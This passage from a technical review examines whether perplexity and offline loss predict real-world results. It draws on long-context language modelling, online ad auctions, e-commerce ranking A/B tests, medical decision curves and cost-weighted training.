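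Chakrabarti tested a repair that intervenes when the model and the oracle diverge. It reduces the variation in their disagreement across possible next tokens while keeping the average disagreement fixed. With the best setting for each of six models from three families, the repair cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. The method needs a stronger model running at every step, so it can't help the developer of the strongest model available.

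### Long texts in which few tokens matter

A model can predict most words in a long document from the few sentences before them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) found that LLaMA2, which can use only 4,096 tokens of context, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts. Perplexity was therefore a poor indicator of whether a model could answer questions about a long document.

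Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose scoring only the tokens that depend on distant text in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* They run a reference model twice, once with the full document and once with only a short stretch before each token. A token counts if the full document raises its log probability by more than 2 nats and the reference model then predicts it fairly well. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with the full document. In a test where a model must find a number in a long list, this rule separated the answer from the surrounding words with 98.2% accuracy.

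*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) used a similar rule on 10,000 government reports and found that only 1.42% of tokens qualified. If a model's loss is 2 nats higher on each of those tokens, its mean loss rises by only 0.028 nats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that if a model predicts some sufficiently long sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence on which it has very low perplexity but still makes a mistake.

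Fang and colleagues found almost no correlation between ordinary perplexity and scores on LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, but a correlation of −0.96 for perplexity on the selected tokens. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All were trained on the same data in the same order, but they differed in small design choices, such as how the network normalises its internal signals and how much of the preceding text some layers can use. After further training on long texts, their scores on one long-document benchmark ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

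Ordinary loss predicted these differences poorly. The loss at the end of initial training explained 29% of the variation in scores, and the loss after the training on long texts explained only 6%. Among 11 held-out collections of text, the best predictor was a sample of Wikipedia, which explained 39%. The number of unhelpful design choices in a model, out of four, explained 67%. Perplexity on the selected tokens agreed closely with both long-document benchmarks. The models' short-text scores were very similar, which weakens any correlation with them, but developers face the same difficulty when they choose between similar designs. These results also limit the earlier finding that loss ranks models from the same recipe, because even small changes in architecture can disrupt that ranking.

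Fang and colleagues also give the selected tokens more weight in the training loss, which improved accuracy on a retrieval test by up to 22%. In a separate test, reported in *Revisiting Long-context Modeling from Context Denoising Perspective* (2025), a Llama model's average score on 12 long-document tasks rose from 25.5 to 32.9 during this kind of training.

The weighted score is noisy when a document has few relevant tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) left out documents with fewer than ten such tokens because their scores were sometimes extremely high. The weighting can also make predictions worse when most of the relevant information is nearby. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) used perplexity to predict which styles of written reasoning would work best as training data. Ordinary perplexity had a rank correlation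 of 0.82 with the training results, while two versions of the weighted score had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62.

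## Field evidence from medicine, advertising and online travel

Companies that sell advertising or hotel rooms can check directly whether better predictions lead to better decisions by running an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the old or new model and compare clicks, sales or profit. The harm from a mistake is also clearer in advertising and medicine than it is for a chatbot. An advertiser knows what a sale is worth, and a doctor can say roughly how many unnecessary procedures they would accept to find one cancer.

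### Better forecasts without better results

Bernardi and colleagues reviewed about 150 models used at the travel site Booking.com. According to a summary of their paper, *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), the models brought the company substantial value, but making a model more accurate did not necessarily add to it. Sometimes there was nothing left to gain, or the old and new models agreed about most customers, so few people saw any difference. A model could also get better at predicting clicks without producing more bookings, or predict so well that customers found it unsettling.

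The search engine Bing ranks advertisements by the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance of a click, with an adjustable exponent on the prediction. *Predictive Model Performance* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a new click model that improved a rescaled version of log loss by 19.5% on recorded data. In a live test, however, clicks per page of results fell by 10%.

The new model overestimated click rates, mostly for advertisements that people rarely click. Suppose an advertisement has a true click rate of 0.1% and the model predicts 0.2%. The error adds only 0.0003 nats of loss, but it can double the advertisement's rank score and put it above a better one. If another advertisement has a true rate of 10%, correcting a prediction of 15% lowers the loss by 0.011 nats. That is enough to offset 35 errors like the first, though this advertisement would probably have appeared anyway.

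Yi and colleagues recommend rerunning past auctions with the new forecasts and estimating clicks from the logs. For a second model, this simulation predicted 40% more clicks per page, and the live test showed 39% more. Rescaled log loss had also improved, by 78%, so this time it correctly indicated that the new model would do better. They had also used the simulation to choose the auction settings, so the gain can't all be attributed to better forecasts.

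### Scoring forecasts by profit

*Offline Evaluation of Response Prediction in Online Advertising Auctions* (Chapelle, 2015) builds the auction into the score. A company that values a click at $v$ and predicts a click with probability $p$ bids $pv$. If the highest competing bid $c$ is lower, the company wins and pays $c$. A forecasting error changes the outcome only if it moves the bid across $c$, so $c/v$ acts as the decision threshold for $p$.

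Replaying old auctions at their recorded prices has a flaw. The logs contain only auctions that the company won, and a model that predicts too high would win them all again at the same prices. Chapelle therefore averages the profit over a range of competing bids $\tilde c$ around the recorded one:

$$\text{expected profit} = \int_0^{pv} (yv - \tilde c)\,\Pr(\tilde c \mid c)\,d\tilde c$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise. If all competing bids are equally likely, this reduces to squared error weighted by $v^2$, up to constants. Chapelle compared two models at the advertising company Criteo on 25 groups of websites, and measured how well each offline score predicted where the new model would earn more:

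| Offline measure | Correlation with live difference in profit |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.28 |
| Squared error weighted by value | 0.44 |
| Profit at recorded prices | 0.24 |
| Expected profit over a range of prices | 0.61 |

The last figure is probably a little high, because Chapelle chose the spread of competing bids that gave the best correlation on the same test. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and leaves out log loss.

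### Recent live tests

Offline scores can predict online performance very well. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, compared 114 pairs of product-ranking models at Amazon by mixing both models' results in the lists that customers saw. On the 101 pairs with a statistically significant difference in units sold, offline scores based on actual purchases ranked the better model higher 94% to 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 78% for scores based on each product's estimated probability of purchase. The scores' accuracy depended much more on what was counted as success than on the formula used.

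A score that predicts one outcome well can still be misleading about another. The retailer OTTO tested five versions of its recommender for two weeks, with about 5.3 million impressions each. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports that versions with higher recall (the share of relevant items that appeared in the top 20) had a higher click rate and more units sold overall, but a lower conversion rate.

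Pinterest engineers Cheng, Wang and colleagues described new models that predict whether an advertisement will lead to a purchase or other action. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Pinterest — Bridging the Gap* (2026), a summary of their post, the models cut offline error by 20% to 45% and had a lower log loss in every range of predicted probabilities. But in live tests, the cost per purchase or other action was unchanged or slightly higher.

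The engineers ruled out faulty offline scoring, slow responses and the small share of traffic the new model had received. They found that the live system lacked several inputs the model had used in training, such as recent visits to the advertiser's site. It also combined encodings of users and advertisements from different versions of the model. Supplying the missing inputs lowered the live loss, but better forecasts still helped only if they changed which advertisements reached the final auction. Only one or two of several models with strong offline gains produced clear live gains.

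Other recent reports disagree about how far to trust offline scores. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) reports that offline gains in ranking at one delivery company had consistently carried over to live tests. The first version of the company's new ranker raised orders from shops new to the customer by 5.5%. In *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) consider offline scores too inaccurate even for choosing which models to A/B test, and they developed faster live tests for that purpose.

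GitHub ran full A/B tests on 20 candidate models for suggesting code edits in Copilot, its programming assistant. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compared the results with five offline benchmarks. One benchmark's count of undesirable suggestions seemed to correspond to changes in how often users dismissed suggestions, but the paper does not present any offline score as a validated way to rank models by live performance. Twenty candidates are too few to settle whether any score can do this, because a correlation across all 20 would have to exceed about 0.44 to be significant, even if only one comparison were made.

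### Decision curves in medicine

Medical researchers can rarely run so many live tests, but they can score a model on recorded patients by the decisions it would have led to. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. For a threshold $t$, the net benefit among $n$ patients is

$$\frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

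Among patients whose predicted risk is above the threshold, those with the disease are true positives and those without it are false positives. At the threshold of 0.20 from the earlier cancer example, each false positive has a quarter of the weight of a true positive.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. Two invented models each sort the patients into a low-risk and a high-risk group, and both correctly predict the share of each group that has cancer:

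| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group | 800 patients, 20 cancers | 700 patients, 7 cancers |
| High-risk group | 200 patients, 80 cancers | 300 patients, 93 cancers |
| Cross-entropy, nats | 0.228 | 0.225 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.082 |

At a threshold of 0.20, model C leads to 80 useful procedures and 120 unnecessary ones, so its net benefit is $(80 - 120/4)/1000 = 0.050$. This is worth as much as finding 50 cancers per 1,000 patients with no unnecessary procedures. Model D finds 13 more cancers but leads to 87 more unnecessary procedures, which is more than the 52 that a ratio of four to one allows. Yet D has the lower cross-entropy, and both models are perfectly calibrated.

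A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold. The curves for C and D cross at about 0.13, so D is better for anyone with a lower threshold. The plot also includes the policies of treating nobody and treating everybody. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero, while treating everybody has a net benefit of −0.125 at a threshold of 0.20 and 0.053 at 0.05.

Net benefit doesn't require an estimate of the entropy floor, because it depends only on decisions and recorded outcomes. But it is still an offline score, which assumes that doctors follow the model and that future patients resemble the recorded ones.

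### Training on the cost of decisions

If the costs are known, developers could also train on them. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, reviews methods that do this. The standard approach is to predict, then optimise: a model trained on squared error or log loss forecasts unknown costs, and a solver picks the plan that looks cheapest. Decision-focused learning trains the model on the regret of that plan instead. If $\hat c$ are the forecast costs, $c$ the true costs and $z^*(\hat c)$ the plan that is cheapest under the forecast, the loss is

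$$c \cdot z^*(\hat c) - c \cdot z^*(c)$$

Value-aware training of dynamics models applies a similar idea to planning. This training is difficult because small changes in a forecast usually leave the plan unchanged. Suppose two routes take 30 and 32 minutes, but the model predicts 31.5 and 31. The driver takes the slower route and loses two minutes. Raising the second forecast by 0.1 would not change the choice, so the derivative of the loss is zero and ordinary gradient-based training can't correct the error.

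Researchers get around this in several ways. *PolyStepOR* (2026) makes larger changes to the model and observes the resulting costs. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) runs the solver less often by guiding training with the solver's Lagrange multipliers, which measure how much each constraint adds to the cost.

The evidence for training on the decision loss is mixed. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) concludes from earlier work that this approach is valuable when accurate predictions don't lead to good decisions. *Hidden Representation Clustering with Multi-Task Representation Learning towards Robust Online Budget Allocation* (2025) warns that it increases the risk of overfitting. A 2022 comparison by Toon Vanderschueren and colleagues found that using the costs when making decisions mattered more than using them in training.

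The clearest success in live use came from a much simpler change. *Cost-sensitive Learning for Utility Optimization in Online Advertising Auctions* (Vasile, Lefortier and Chapelle, 2016) multiplies the log loss on each example by the value of a sale to the advertiser. They show that when sales are rare and the competing bid is close to the company's own, the slope of this weighted loss approximately matches the slope of lost profit.

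In their illustration, a model has to give the same forecast for two equally common advertisers. One gets a sale from 0.1% of its advertisements, with each sale worth 50, and the other gets a sale from 1%, with each sale worth 5. Ordinary log loss is lowest at a forecast of 0.55%, and weighted log loss at 0.18%, which is much closer to the most profitable forecast of 0.1%.

Weighting by the full value caused overfitting. On public data with assumed sale values, it raised a profit estimate by 1.29% in training but only 0.18% on test data. Weighting by the square root of the value raised the estimate less in training (0.89%) but more on test data (0.30%). In an A/B test at Criteo on more than a billion advertisements, weighted training raised the return on spending by 2%.

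### When neutral training works better

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found the opposite for a different kind of weighting. They trained networks to classify 91,324 chest X-rays, each with one disease label or none, and counted errors on one chosen disease 99 times as heavily as errors on any other class. They compared two methods. Weighted training used these weights in the cross-entropy. The alternative trained on ordinary cross-entropy, then adjusted each predicted probability $q_y$ with the weights $w$:

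$$\tilde p_y = \frac{w_y q_y}{\sum_k w_k q_k}$$

This turns a 2% probability of pneumonia, for example, into 67%. They also fine-tuned image classifiers on two standard collections of small photographs, giving extra weight to cats in one and maple trees in the other. Each figure in the table is an average of five training runs, scored on test data. Utility is the weighted share of correct classifications, so higher is better:

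| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss: weighted training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weighted training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
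| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Neutral training followed by adjustment gave a lower loss in every case, even though the other networks had trained on that loss. Decisions improved less than the loss did, and for two diseases they did not improve.

Autor and colleagues explain this by separating what a network learns from the forecast it outputs. With weights of 99 to 1, the forecast that minimizes the weighted loss is 92% for a patient whose true risk is 10% and 99% for one whose true risk is 50%. Both forecasts are high, so the network gains little by learning to tell the two patients apart. If the two types of patient are equally common, learning the difference lowers ordinary cross-entropy by 0.10 nats. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same ratio and an average of 1, it lowers the weighted loss by only 0.008 nats. The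 weights do increase the gain from telling some very low risks apart, such as 0.1% and 0.5%.

This account fits the results, but the experiments don't separate it from other explanations. Only about 190 training images showed pneumonia, and multiplying the influence of so few images by 99 could also make training noisier. Autor and colleagues reply that if noise were the whole explanation, neutral training should win even without the adjustment, but it doesn't. That reply isn't decisive, because unadjusted forecasts will score badly on the weighted loss whatever the network has learned.

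The results are consistent with Criteo's. Vasile and colleagues weighted both possible outcomes of an advertisement equally, so the true probability remained the best forecast. The weights only determined which advertisers the model should predict most accurately, which helps when a simple model can't fit them all. Autor and colleagues weighted one outcome more than another, which changes the best forecast. Adjusting the probabilities after training can make the same change exactly, and it keeps the original probabilities available to users who weigh the outcomes differently.

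Training on ordinary cross-entropy and applying the costs afterwards therefore seems the better default for a flexible network when costs depend on the outcome. The evidence is still narrow, because Autor and colleagues tested mainly one cost ratio, on image classification, and no doctor used the forecasts. Three of the same researchers had found only small differences in earlier work that treated pneumonia as a yes/no question.

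### What live tests cannot separate

A model with a lower log loss may bring no gain in use because log loss was the wrong measure, or because the live system differs from the one developers scored. The delivery company DoorDash lists mismatched inputs, seasonal changes in customer behaviour and faults in running the model among the possible causes. Its engineers check for mismatched inputs by scoring the model again on live traffic, with the inputs prepared as they were offline. Few published comparisons include such checks, so some of the failures attributed to offline scores may have had other causes.

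How a product presents predictions also affects the result. At Booking.com, an artificial delay that made pages about 30% slower cut conversions by about 0.5%, so a more accurate but slower model could lose sales. Changing a model can also affect other parts of a business. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* reports that a delivery company's advertising revenue fell by 0.43% when it introduced the third version of its ranker. The company attributes the drop to advertisements still relying on an older model.

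A/B tests can also pick the wrong model. They measure two models on different groups of users, whereas an offline comparison uses the same data for both, so many errors cancel. If a live test measures each model's sales rate with an independent standard error of 1 point, the difference between the models has a standard error of 1.4 points. If offline estimates have standard errors of 2 points and a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.9 points. Konishi and Ushiku (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, show that offline evaluation can therefore choose the wrong algorithm less often than an A/B test, although it estimates each algorithm's performance less accurately.

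Companies also choose which models to test and which results to publish. At Airbnb, a new ranking model can launch only after a statistically significant gain in a key business measure, and *JourneyFormer* (2026) describes such launches as very rare. If companies mostly write about models that launched, readers will see too many cases in which offline and live gains agreed. Surprising failures also make good papers, which biases the published record in the opposite direction.

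Testing only the most promising models makes offline scores look less useful than they are. Suppose offline and live performance are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.7 across all the models a company trains. If the company runs live tests on only the top tenth by offline score, the correlation among those models falls to about 0.37.
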